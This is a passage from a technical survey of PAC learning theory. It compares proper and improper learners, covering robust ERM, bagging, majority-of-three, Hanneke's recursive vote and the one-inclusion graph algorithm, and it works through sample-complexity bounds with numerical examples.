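where k is the projection number. The confidence term now has no factor of k, but the term in d still has one that the lower bound lacks.

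Every ERM succeeds with about d log(1/ε)/ε examples. Ignoring constants, the 2020 bound is smaller than this only if ε is below k^(−k²), and the 2026 bound only if ε is below k^(−k). For half-planes, where k = 4, these thresholds are about 2·10^(−10) and 1/256. For the subsets of exactly 10 points, where k = 991, neither bound is smaller at any practical accuracy. The theorem is more useful for identifying the classes where a proper learner can avoid the logarithmic factor as ε tends to zero than for predicting how much data a proper learner needs. The optimal bound for half-spaces doesn't depend on the theorem, since the support vector machine is proper and achieves it without any factor of k.

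### When the input may change

In ordinary binary classification, requiring a learner to be proper increases the data it needs by at most a logarithmic factor, because every ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension. This bound no longer holds if the classifier must withstand small adversarial changes to its input. For example, an image classifier might have to give the right answer even after someone has altered every pixel slightly.

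Each point x has a set U(x) of allowed perturbations, which the learner knows. The training data are unperturbed. The robust error of a classifier is the probability, over a new example (x, y), that the classifier gives some point of U(x) a label other than y. Robust ERM, the natural counterpart of ERM, outputs a member of H that minimises the robust error on the training sample. Adversarial training, a common way to make neural networks robust, approximates robust ERM. In the robust realizable case, some member of H has zero robust error.

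Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. For a learner given m examples, they use 3m points whose perturbation sets, small balls around the points, do not overlap. For every set B of exactly m of these points, they define a hypothesis h_B that is negative at one point inside the ball around each member of B and positive everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a negative point.

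The VC dimension of H is at most 1, because H can't produce all four labellings of any pair of points. If both points are private to the same hypothesis, they always have the same label. If they are private to different hypotheses, they are never both negative. If either point is private to no hypothesis, that point is always positive.

Every h_B labels the original 3m points correctly as positive, so ordinary learning is trivial. But h_B is not robust at the m points of B, because an adversary can move each of them to a private point. For robust error, the class therefore behaves like the m-point subsets of the 3m points. Let the target be h_B for a random B, and draw examples uniformly from the 2m points outside B. After m examples, the learner has not seen at least m of these 2m points and can't distinguish them from the m points of B. Any hypothesis it outputs from the class has m vulnerable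 points, and on average at least m/2 of them lie outside B. The expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4, so for some target the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Each such construction makes proper learners fail for one sample size m. To make them fail for every m on a single class, Montasser and colleagues place one construction for each m in a separate region. They change each hypothesis so that it mislabels the original points in every region but its own, which leaves the VC dimension at 1. A learner that picks a hypothesis from the wrong region fails completely, and one that picks from the right region faces the problem above, so no finite number of examples is enough for any proper learner.

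Yet the function that is positive everywhere solves all these problems without data. No hypothesis in the class is negative on a whole ball, so in the robust realizable case every label is positive. This function does the same job as "negative everywhere" did for the thousand-point class. The hollow star number is also very large. If we take one private point from each hypothesis and label them all positive, no h_B fits the list, but changing any one label produces a list that the corresponding hypothesis fits. For m = 10, this star has 30,045,015 points, one for each way to choose 10 out of 30.

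The construction needs huge perturbation sets. With m = 10, each of the 30 points belongs to 10,015,005 of the sets B, so its ball must contain that many private points. If no point has more than p perturbations, the penalty this construction imposes on proper learners grows only like log p. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that in that case robust ERM learns from about d log(p)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues left open whether natural classes, such as neural networks of a given architecture, have a gap between proper and improper robust learning.

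### Voting against the adversary

The same paper proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets. The learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the training sample with on the order of d examples, which produces finitely many hypotheses. It then extends the sample by adding every allowed perturbation of every training point, with that point's label. The extended sample may be infinite, but the learner needs only one representative for each way these hypotheses can classify a point.

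Ordinary VC theory guarantees that, for any weighting of these representatives, one of the hypotheses has a weighted error below 1/3. Boosting, a method that repeatedly shifts weight to the points that earlier hypotheses got wrong, can therefore combine the hypotheses into a majority vote that is correct on every perturbation of every training point. The vote stays correct with only a small random selection of these hypotheses, so a limited number of training examples determines the final classifier. The standard sample compression argument then bounds its robust error on new data.

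The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension after points and hypotheses exchange roles. The resulting sample complexity is

O((d·d* log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε).

For half-spaces, d* is of the same order as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, the product d·d* can reach 20,470. The bound is therefore exponential in d in the worst case, and the paper raised the question of whether a linear bound was possible.

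Two papers in 2026 showed that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants, provided that the learner may output a predictor outside H. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough in the realizable case. Its learner draws many random resamples of the training data, runs robust ERM on each and takes a majority vote. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same bound with a different vote, and also proved an agnostic bound of O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²).

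A vote can succeed where each of its members fails, because the members may be vulnerable to different perturbations. In the construction above, an adversary can defeat any single h_B at m points. But each private point is negative for only one hypothesis, so a vote among any three different hypotheses from the same region is positive on every ball there. Montasser's proof shows more generally that, for a typical test example, many hypotheses trained on random samples may each have a perturbation that defeats it, but no single perturbation defeats more than a small fraction of them.

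Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the training sample and takes a majority vote. In their proof, they hide each training example in turn and let q be the number of hidden examples on which the vote makes a robust error. For each of these, they fix one perturbation that the vote gets wrong. At least half of the hypotheses trained without that example also get this perturbation wrong, and these make up at least a quarter of all hypotheses. So at least 1/16 of all training subsets produce a hypothesis that errs on at least q/5 of the q fixed perturbations.

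But a hypothesis trained on an example is correct at all its perturbations. A given pattern of r errors can therefore come only from subsets that omit all r of those examples, which is a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets. When q exceeds d, H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns on the q perturbations. Together these facts give

1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5),

which is false once q is larger than 60d. The leave-one-out error is thus of order d/m, and averaging over many initial segments of the sample turns this into a guarantee with high probability.

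The dual VC dimension, d*, still affects computation. Montasser's learner calls robust ERM on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times. A learner that can access the class only through such calls may fail if it makes fewer than d* of them, however many examples it has. Ordinary learning needs only one call to ERM when the class has finite VC dimension.

The counting argument also shows when a robust learner can output a member of H. Instead of the vote, the learner outputs a member of H that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent, where k is the projection number. If this hypothesis errs on a perturbation of a hidden example, at least 1/k of the hypotheses trained without that example err on the same perturbation. This argument gives Hanneke and Shaeiri's improved bound for proper learners, which also holds for robust error. Half-spaces in n dimensions have projection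 number n + 2, so a proper learner can learn them robustly against any perturbation sets, from O((n² log n + log(1/δ))/ε) examples for n ≥ 2.

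## How does a vote among consistent learners remove the extra factor?

A majority vote among three consistent learners needs only O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples on every binary class of finite VC dimension d, which is optimal up to constants. This holds even if the learners are badly chosen ERMs, each of which would need an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on its own. The vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the learners are wrong there, and learners trained on separate data seldom make the same mistakes.

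### Three learners on separate samples

The rule, called majority-of-three, splits the n training examples into three parts of m = n/3 examples each and runs the same consistent learner on each part. It then labels each new point with the label that at least two of the three hypotheses agree on. The resulting function often lies outside H, as it must for classes where every proper learner needs the extra logarithmic factor. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, who analysed the rule in *Majority-of-Three* (2024), call it arguably the simplest possible improper algorithm, because two hypotheses have no majority when they disagree.

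In the earlier example, the class contains all subsets of at most 10 out of 1,000 points, the target is the empty set, and the distribution is uniform. After 3,000 examples, about 50 points are still unseen. The largest-set ERM mislabels 10 of them, so its error is 0.01.

If we split the same 3,000 examples into three parts, each voter has about 368 unseen points and also mislabels 10, so no voter is better than the single ERM. But suppose each voter's 10 mislabelled points are drawn at random from those it hasn't seen. A given voter then mislabels any given point with probability 0.01, and two given voters both mislabel it with probability 0.0001. Over 1,000 points and three pairs of voters, the vote mislabels 0.3 points on average, which is an error of 0.0003.

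The vote gains much less if the learner always picks the lowest-numbered unseen points, since the voters' mistakes then crowd into the same part of the domain. The average numbers of mislabelled points are approximately:

| Training examples | One ERM on all of them | Vote, random choice | Vote, lowest numbers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 4,500 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 6,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

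With 6,000 examples, the single ERM's training set contains almost every point, while each voter trains on only 2,000 examples, which leave out about 135 points. Splitting the data therefore makes the vote do worse at some sample sizes than a single run of the same ERM on all the data.

For this class, a short calculation shows that the vote never needs the logarithm, whatever the tie-breaking and whatever the distribution. Let P(x) be the probability of point x, and let p(x) be the chance that one voter errs there. A consistent voter can err at x only if its m examples missed x, so p(x) is at most (1 − P(x))^m. Two independent voters both err at x with probability p(x)². The expected probability of the region where both err is therefore

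Σ P(x) p(x)² ≤ Σ P(x)(1 − P(x))^m · p(x) ≤ (1/(em)) · Σ p(x).

The last step uses the inequality P(x)(1 − P(x))^m < 1/(em), as in the analysis of the smallest-set ERM. The remaining sum is the average number of points that one voter mislabels, which is at most 10 when the target is empty. Three pairs of voters give an expected error of at most 30/(em), or about 33/n. With 3,311 examples the bound is below 0.01. If the target has 10 positive points, a voter can mislabel up to 20 points, and the bound doubles.

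The vote's advantage grows as the required error shrinks. For an empty target and an error of one in a million, the largest-set ERM needs about 138 million examples on a uniform distribution over 10 million points, while the vote needs no more than 33 million on any distribution.

### Why the overlap has no logarithm

The general proof uses the VC dimension, because in most classes a hypothesis can err on infinitely many points and we can't count them. Again let p(x) be the probability, over a random sample of m examples, that the learner errs at x. For a random test point X, the expected error of one voter is E[p(X)], and the expected probability that two given voters both err is E[p(X)²]. The expected error of the vote is then at most 3E[p(X)²].

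Squaring p(x) helps little where it is large. If a voter errs at a point with probability 1/2, two voters both err there with probability 1/4. The proof therefore has to show that points with large p(x) are rare.

Fix a level a between 0 and 1. Let G be the set of points where p(x) exceeds a, and let β be the probability of G. Inside G, the learner's average error is more than a. But about βm of its training examples fall in G, and it labels all of them correctly. The classical guarantee for consistent learners, applied to the distribution inside G, limits its average error there to the order of d log(βm/d)/(βm). Both statements can be true only if β is small:

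P(p(X) > a) = β ≤ C · d log(e/a) / (am),

where C is a constant. For example, the points where the learner errs more than half the time have a total probability of order d/m.

For any quantity between 0 and 1, the mean of its square is the integral of 2a times the probability that it exceeds a. So

E[p(X)²] ≤ ∫₀¹ 2a · C d log(e/a)/(am) da = (2Cd/m) · ∫₀¹ log(e/a) da = 4Cd/m.

The factor a from the square cancels the 1/a in the tail bound, and the integral that remains equals 2. The vote's expected error is at most 12Cd/m, which is 36Cd/n, with no logarithmic factor.

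For a single voter, E[p(X)] is the integral of P(p(X) > a) without the factor a. The tail bound then contributes log(e/a)/a, whose integral diverges near zero. Since no probability exceeds 1, we can replace the tail bound by 1 wherever it is larger, which happens for a below about (d/m) log(m/d). That range alone contributes (d/m) log(m/d) to the bound on the expected error, which is why the single learner's bound has a logarithmic factor.

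Some learners do behave this way. For example, when the largest-set ERM picks its points at random, it errs with probability 0.01 at each of the domain's 1,000 points. These errors make up the whole error of a single ERM, and squaring their probability reduces it a hundredfold, to 0.0001.

Aden-Ali and colleagues proved the expectation bound in 2024. They divided the domain into slices on which p(x) lies between consecutive powers of 1/2, then bounded the probability of each slice instead of using the integral. The proof requires the voters to be independent, so they must train on separate examples.

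In *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) use the same squaring to bound how much a classifier reveals about its training data. They arrange 2n examples in n pairs, choose one from each pair at random for training, and bound how many bits the classifier's errors on all 2n examples reveal about those choices. A learner that reveals few bits and has low training error also has low true error.

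Any ERM reveals at most O(d log n) bits, and *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* showed that proper learners can't always remove the log n factor. A vote among five learners trained on separate parts of the data reveals only O(d) bits if each voter already has an optimal expected error, as majority-of-three does. The proof needs five voters because it can't control the errors of the voter whose part of the data includes the pair in question. If the vote is wrong, at least three voters are wrong, including at least two of the other four.

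### From Simon's vote to bagging

As with stable compression, a bound on the average error gives only a weak guarantee for unlucky samples, whereas the optimal high-probability bound only adds ln(1/δ) to d. Earlier work on voting achieved this stronger guarantee using more complicated votes.

In 2015 Simon proposed a vote in which one learner trains on the first third of the data, another on the first two thirds and another on everything. Suppose the first learner errs on a region of probability r. The next learner has m additional examples, of which about rm fall in that region, and it labels all of these correctly. As in the analysis of the closure algorithm, the classical bound inside the region limits the probability that both err to the order of

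(d/m) · log(rm/d).

For the closure algorithm, r was of order d/m. Here the classical bound guarantees only that r is at most of order (d/m) log(m/d), so, ignoring the δ term, the overlap is at most of order (d/m) log log(m/d).

Simon's general version has 2K − 1 voters. The vote is wrong only if at least K of them are wrong, and repeating the argument replaces log(m/d) with the logarithm taken K times. With seven voters (K = 4), this reduces even m/d = 10^80 to less than 1.6. But the constant in the bound grows like 4^K·√K, so adding voters indefinitely doesn't give an optimal bound.

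For the class of sets of at most d points, Simon proved that the vote of three is already optimal with any ERM. Aden-Ali and colleagues later resolved the open question of whether this holds for every class by finding a counterexample. For unions of at most 2d intervals on a line, the vote's error is of order (d/n) log log(n/d) with probability at least 2/3.

The ERM in this example finds long intervals that contain no point from the first half of its sample. It labels as positive some shorter intervals inside them that also contain no point from the second half. When it trains on the first two thirds of the data, the first half of its sample is exactly the first voter's training data, so it repeats some of that voter's mistakes. Two of the learners in Simon's vote have more data than they would in majority-of-three, but the learners can make the same mistakes because their samples overlap.

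Hanneke removed the remaining factor by choosing more carefully how the samples overlap. His algorithm divides the data into quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ and makes three recursive calls, each of which divides S₀ further in the same way. All hypotheses from call 1 also train on S₂ and S₃, those from call 2 on S₁ and S₃, and those from call 3 on S₁ and S₂. The algorithm outputs the majority vote of all the hypotheses.

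No hypothesis from call 1 has seen S₁, while all hypotheses from calls 2 and 3 fit it. S₁ can therefore serve as fresh data for Simon's argument, with the combined vote of call 1 replacing the first learner. By induction, that vote has an error r of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, where m is now the size of the whole sample. At a fixed confidence, log(rm/d) is therefore bounded by a constant, and the recursion does not accumulate logarithmic factors from one level to the next.

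Whenever the overall vote misclassifies a point, so do the combined vote of at least one call and at least a quarter of the hypotheses from the other two calls. Hanneke's proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 1800(d + ln(18/δ))/(m + 1).

For m training examples, the number of voters is about m^0.79. When m = 4^10, roughly a million, this gives 3^10 = 59,049 voters, each trained on about two thirds of the data. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) gives another optimal learner with a different computational trade-off.

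Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is the same vote over random resamples that Montasser used for robust learning. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that 18 ln(2m/δ) resamples are enough for the optimal bound, each with between 0.02m and m draws with replacement. For the same million examples and δ = 0.01, that is 345 voters instead of 59,049.

Hanneke's argument does not apply directly to random samples, because a few dozen of them together contain nearly all the training data and leave almost no fresh examples. Larsen instead considers all possible samples of the given size and sorts them into groups that overlap in much the same way as Hanneke's samples. Hanneke's analysis shows that it is rare for a substantial minority of a group's hypotheses to err at the same point. If a third of the hypotheses from all possible samples err at a point, then a substantial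 minority errs there in a constant fraction of the groups, so such points are also rare. A few hundred random samples approximate the vote over all possible samples closely enough.

Montasser found a shorter proof of the same kind of result, using the bound on E[p(X)²]. If one of n training examples is hidden, a random sample of n − 1 draws from all n misses it with probability at least 1/e. Learners that never see the hidden example therefore err on it at most e times as often as learners whose samples may include it. If at least half of the learners that never see it err on it, then p(x) is at least 1/(2e) at that example. By Markov's inequality, this holds for at most a fraction 4e²·E[p(X)²] of the examples, which is of order d/n. This fraction bounds the leave-one-out error of the vote over all random samples. The argument still works when an adversary may alter the test point, and the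 robust bound in the previous section is based on it.

### High probability with three voters

Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that majority-of-three achieves the optimal high-probability bound, except for an extra factor of log log(min(n/d, 1/δ)) on the term in d. They conjectured that this factor was unnecessary. *On the Majority of Three Conjecture* (Rawal, 2026) proved the conjecture on 1 June, and ten days later *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gave a much shorter proof. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy had used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to look for simplifications, and one of its attempts led them to the recursive argument in the final version.

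Let Z be the probability of the region where two given voters both err. Z depends on their training samples, and its average is E[p(X)²]. To show that Z is rarely much larger than its average, the proof bounds the average of Z^q for larger powers q. For fixed voters, Z^q is the probability that q independent test points all fall in the region. Since the voters are independent of each other,

E[Z^q] = E[p_q(X₁, …, X_q)²],

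where p_q is the probability that one voter errs at all q points.

The proof then adds the test points one at a time. Suppose a voter errs at the points chosen so far, an event of probability p. Let α(x) be its chance of also erring at x, given this event. The argument about the region G now gives

P(α(X) > a) ≤ (160/(am)) · (d log(e/a) + log(e/p)).

With no earlier points, p is 1 and this is the previous tail bound with an explicit constant. When there are earlier points, the condition may be a rare event on which the voter has unusually high error. But the chance that a consistent learner has a large error inside G falls exponentially with the number of examples in G, so conditioning on an event of probability p weakens the bound by at most a term of order log(1/p).

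Each new test point again contributes a squared probability, so the factor a cancels 1/a at every step. The terms log(e/p) accumulate, but only enough to add q to d. The result is

(E[Z^q])^(1/q) ≤ 62,400 · (d + q)/m.

The error of the whole vote is at most the sum over the three pairs, so the same kind of bound holds for it. By Markov's inequality for the q-th power, that error exceeds e times its bound with probability at most e^(−q). This probability is at most δ when q is ln(1/δ) rounded up, which is 5 for δ = 0.01.

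The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the vote ≤ 10^7 · (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The guarantee holds for every class H of VC dimension d, every distribution and target in the realizable case, and every fixed deterministic rule that outputs a consistent member of H. The largest-set ERM is such a rule if it breaks ties in a fixed way. The designer therefore doesn't need to find a good tie-breaking rule, or to know whether the class has one.

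The constant of 10^7 is far too large for the theorem to predict actual sample sizes. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 14.6 billion examples, while the classical bound guarantees the same accuracy for any single ERM with 29,500. At moderate δ, the new bound is smaller than the classical one only when n/d is around 2^(5,000,000) or more. Much of the constant's size comes from the proof. The proof's intermediate numbers give a constant of about 3 million, which Rawal and Zhivotovskiy round up to 10^7, and for sets of at most 10 points the direct calculation gave an expected error of at most 66/n for every target.

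The vote also doesn't improve on an ERM that already breaks ties well. In the same class, the smallest-set ERM has an expected error of at most about 3.7/n on any target and distribution. A vote among three smallest-set ERMs, each trained on a third of the data, can have an expected error of 10.4/n, so it needs nearly three times as many examples for the same guarantee.

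## How can a rule that predicts one point at a time do better than ERM?

An ERM picks one hypothesis and uses it for every new point. The one-inclusion graph algorithm instead predicts the label of each new point separately. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) published it in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, and proved that after n examples its expected error is at most d/(n + 1), with no logarithmic factor, on every binary class of VC dimension d.

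For the class of 10-point subsets of a 1,000-point set, every proper learner needs about 4,500 examples to reduce its average error to 0.005 on the hard distributions. The one-inclusion graph algorithm needs at most 1,999 for this class or any other with d = 10.

### The graph on three points

The algorithm adds the new point to the n training points and ignores the labels at first. It builds the one-inclusion graph, whose vertices are all the labellings of these n + 1 points that H allows, with an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. It then directs each edge towards one of its ends. The directions may depend on the n + 1 points, but not on their labels or on which point is the new one.

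For example, let H be the class of intervals, and take three points on a line. H allows every labelling except 101, which leaves seven labellings, joined by nine edges. Suppose every arrow points to the labelling with fewer 1s:

| Labelling | Arrows leaving it |
|---|---|
| 000 | none |
| 100 | to 000 |
| 010 | to 000 |
| 001 | to 000 |
| 110 | to 100 and 010 |
| 011 | to 010 and 001 |
| 111 | to 110 and 011 |

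To predict the new point's label, the algorithm finds the labellings that match the n known labels. If the outer points have label 1 and the middle point is new, only 111 matches, so the algorithm predicts 1. If the first two points have label 1 and the third is new, both 110 and 111 match. They differ only at the new point, so an edge joins them. That edge points to 110, so the algorithm predicts 0.

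Suppose the true labelling is 110, and we hide each point in turn. With the first point hidden, 010 and 110 both match the other two labels, and the arrow leads to 010, so the prediction is wrong. With the second hidden, the arrow leads to 100, so the prediction is wrong again. With the third hidden, the prediction is right. The algorithm makes two mistakes, one for each arrow that leaves 110. In general, the number of mistakes over all choices of the hidden point equals the number of arrows leaving the true labelling, called its out-degree.

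*The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) describes prediction strategies in general as orientations of this graph. An ERM that ignores the order of its examples also corresponds to an orientation, but many arrows may leave a single labelling. For example, suppose H allows at most one positive point out of three, so that the graph is a star with 000 at its centre. After seeing two 0s, the largest-set ERM labels the remaining point 1, whichever point that is. All three arrows therefore leave 000, and if the true labels are all 0, the ERM is wrong whichever point it has to predict, even though d is only 1.

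The one-inclusion graph algorithm chooses arrows that minimise the largest out-degree. *Relatively Smart* (2026) notes that this minimises the worst-case leave-one-out error on every set of points at once.

### Why d outgoing arrows are enough

The proof depends on the bound |E| ≤ d|V|, where V is the set of allowed labellings and E is the set of edges. For two labels, *One-inclusion Hypergraph Density Revisited* (Simon and Szörényi, 2009) uses an induction that proves this bound in a few lines.

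Suppose we delete the last point from each labelling in V. Let V′ be the set of distinct labellings that remain, and let V″ be the set of those that V contains with both labels at the deleted point. Each labelling in V″ comes from two members of V and every other labelling in V′ comes from one, so |V| = |V′| + |V″|.

V has |V″| edges whose ends differ at the last point. Deleting that point turns every other edge of V into an edge of V′. Two edges of V can turn into the same edge of V′ only if both its ends are in V″, and then it is also an edge of V″. Writing E′ and E″ for the edges of V′ and V″, we get

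|E| ≤ |E′| + |E″| + |V″|.

V′ has VC dimension at most d. V″ has VC dimension at most d − 1, because if it shatters some set, V shatters that set together with the deleted point. Assuming the bound for these smaller sets of labellings,

|E| ≤ d|V′| + (d − 1)|V″| + |V″| = d|V|.

The induction starts from a single labelling, which has no edges. For the intervals, V′ has four labellings and four edges, while V″ has three labellings (00, 01 and 11) and two edges. The sum is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the exact number of edges.

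We need to bound the number of edges within every subset of the labellings, because a bound for the whole graph would still allow the edges to be concentrated around a few labellings. Any subset W also has VC dimension at most d, so at most d|W| edges have both ends in W. Suppose each labelling has d slots, and each edge can be assigned a slot at either of its two ends. For any group of edges, let W be the set of their ends. The group contains at most d|W| edges, and d|W| slots are available to them, so by Hall's theorem every edge in the graph can be assigned its own slot. If each edge then points away from the labelling whose slot it uses, no labelling has more than d outgoing edges.

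For intersection-closed classes, we can choose such arrows without Hall's theorem by pointing each one towards the labelling with fewer 1s, as in the table. If k arrows leave a labelling, then it has k points labelled 1 for which H also contains the labelling with just that point changed to 0. By intersecting these labellings, we can change any combination of the k points to 0, so H shatters the k points and k is at most d. With these arrows, the algorithm makes the same predictions as the closure algorithm.

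*Shifting* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein, 2008) sharpened the edge bound. On three points with d = 2, it showed that |E|/|V| is at most 9/7, and the intervals attain this bound. A randomised version of the algorithm, which chooses each arrow's direction with suitable probabilities, therefore errs on a random hidden point with probability at most 3/7, compared with 2/3 for fixed arrows. For fixed arrows, the new guarantee improves on the original only when there are fewer than about 3d points.

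### From hidden points to expected error

The training points and the new point are n + 1 independent draws from one distribution. If we know which points were drawn but not in what order, each is equally likely to be the new one. The probability of a mistake is then the out-degree of the true labelling divided by n + 1, which is at most d/(n + 1). A point that occurs twice causes no mistake, because its label is still known when one copy is hidden. We used the same exchangeability argument earlier to bound the average error of stable compression schemes.

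This proof uses the VC dimension only to count edges on a fixed, finite set of points, and the only fact about probability it needs is that all orders of the points are equally likely. Unlike the proofs for ERM and majority-of-three, it never compares training error with true error, so the argument can work where uniform convergence fails. One example is a version for many labels, in which an edge may join more than two labellings.

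Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) that the bound is optimal to within a factor of 1 + o(1), so even its constant is the best possible in the limit.

### Warmuth's conjecture

As with stable compression, the bound on the average error implies only a weak high-probability bound. By Markov's inequality, the error is at most d/((n + 1)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this requires 99,999 examples, more than three times as many as the classical bound for any ERM. Haussler and colleagues improved the dependence on δ by training the rule on about log(1/δ) separate parts of the data and keeping the predictor with the lowest error on held-out examples. This gives an error of order (d/n) log(1/δ), which is still not optimal.

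In the open problem *The Optimal PAC Algorithm* (2004), Warmuth asked whether any algorithm achieves the optimal bound and conjectured that this one does. Simon still listed the conjecture as open in 2015. Hanneke then answered Warmuth's question by finding an optimal algorithm of a different kind, which left the conjecture open.

Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted the conjecture in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. Limiting the outgoing arrows limits the number of mistakes on each set of n + 1 points, but a designer can still choose arrows that concentrate these mistakes on a few training sets.

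To see how, let H allow at most one positive point out of the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, let all the true labels be 0, and train on two different points. Any three points give a star with 000 at its centre. Since d = 1, one arrow may leave the centre, so for each three points the designer can pick one at which the rule errs when that point is hidden:

| Three points | Hidden point with a wrong prediction | Training points |
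|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 and 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

This rule labels both 2 and 3 positive after training on 1 and 4, and both 1 and 4 positive after training on 2 and 3. These two training pairs, a third of the total, each give an error of 1/2, and the other four give an error of zero. The rule is improper because no member of H has two positive points.

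The two bad pairs both add up to 5. The general construction, for n training examples drawn uniformly from the points 1 to 2n, also uses sums. When the sample contains k different points, a set of k points is marked if its sum leaves a chosen remainder when divided by 2n + 1. No set of k + 1 points contains two marked sets, because they would be formed by deleting different points i and j, and their sums would differ by i − j, which is not a multiple of 2n + 1. The designer can therefore make the rule label every unseen point positive after training on a marked set, and still have at most one arrow leave the centre of each star.

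Since there are 2n + 1 remainders, one of them marks at least 1/(2n + 1) of all sets of k points. At least n of the 2n points are unseen, so the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/(2n + 1). With 1,000 examples, the error is this large for at least one sample in 2,001. For δ = 1/2,001, the optimal bound is of order (1 + ln 2,001)/1,000, or about 0.009. The marked sets come from the Varshamov–Tenengolts error-correcting codes.

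The full theorem covers every class with an infinite star number, such as intervals or half-spaces in two or more dimensions. For each δ between a multiple of d/n and a constant, some version with out-degrees of order d has an error of at least order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. So no guarantee that holds for all such versions can improve on Markov's inequality by more than a constant factor.

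The bad versions, however, require carefully coordinated choices of arrows. If the designer picks the arrow that leaves each star's centre at random, the mistakes spread out, and at most about one training set in n has an error above order (log n)/n. For intersection-closed classes, the closure algorithm is a version that achieves the optimal bound. So the theorem shows that small out-degrees alone don't ensure low error on unlucky samples, but it doesn't rule out a good choice of arrows for each class.

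### A vote over growing samples

In this counterexample, adding one point to a bad training set usually fixes it. A marked set of k points can grow into a marked set of k + 1 points in at most one way, because the new point has to change the remainder by a fixed amount. Any other new point restores correct predictions. This suggests combining rules trained on different amounts of data, and Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* that such a combination works for every class.

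Their learner trains the one-inclusion graph algorithm on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and takes a majority vote of the resulting 3n/4 rules. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the vote ≤ 9.64 · (d + ln(2/δ))/n.

At an ordinary accuracy, with d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this optimal bound requires 14,748 examples, half as many as the classical bound for any ERM. Hanneke's theorem requires about 3.1 million for his vote. The drawback is computation, since each of the 3n/4 rules needs its own graph for every new point.

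In the proof, let r_t be the true error of the rule trained on the first t examples, and let m_t be 1 if this rule mislabels example t + 1 and 0 otherwise. We want to bound the sum of the r_t, but the leave-one-out argument gives information about the m_t. Two martingale arguments connect them. These are versions of the usual concentration bounds for sums in which each term may depend on earlier ones, provided that we control its average given what came before.

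The first argument reads the sample forwards. Once the first t examples are fixed, example t + 1 is a fresh test point, so the average of m_t is exactly r_t. The two sums therefore stay close. With the constants in the paper, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

Σ r_t ≤ 1.44 · Σ m_t + 1.85 · ln(2/δ), approximately.

The second argument shows that the rules make few mistakes along the way by reading the sample backwards. Reading forwards doesn't help, because the training set may already be a bad one, which makes a mistake on the next example likely. Suppose instead that we know which t + 1 examples come first, but not their order, and we know the order of all later examples. Each of the t + 1 examples is equally likely to be the last of these. So m_t is the result of hiding one of them at random, and its average is at most d/(t + 1).

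This bound holds whatever mistakes the rules made on later examples. Those mistakes depend on which examples the later rules trained on, but not on their order, since the algorithm ignores it. Reading backwards, each new term therefore has a small average given all the terms already known. The averages from t = n/4 to n − 1 add up to at most d ln 4, or about 1.39d, and the concentration bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

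Σ m_t ≤ 2.15 · d + 1.22 · ln(2/δ), approximately.

Starting at n/4 removes the logarithm. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the terms d/t add up to about 98 over the whole sample but only about 14 over its last three quarters.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by 3n/4 shows that the average error of the rules is at most 4.82(d + ln(2/δ))/n. Wherever the vote is wrong, at least half of the rules are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice this average.

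The proof requires only that the one-inclusion graph algorithm ignores the order of the examples and has a small leave-one-out error on every realizable sample. Any other rule with these properties can replace it. If a rule depends on the order, averaging its predictions over all orders fixes this without raising the average leave-one-out error. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* does this before applying the same theorem. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) adapts both martingale arguments to data that no hypothesis fits.

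Aden-Ali and colleagues also applied the method to functions with values between 0 and 1, where the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label. For monotone functions, their upper bound on the learner's error falls like 1/n at a fixed confidence, while the upper bound they derive for ERM from uniform convergence falls only like 1/√n. This doesn't show that ERM is worse, because its actual error could be lower than the bound.

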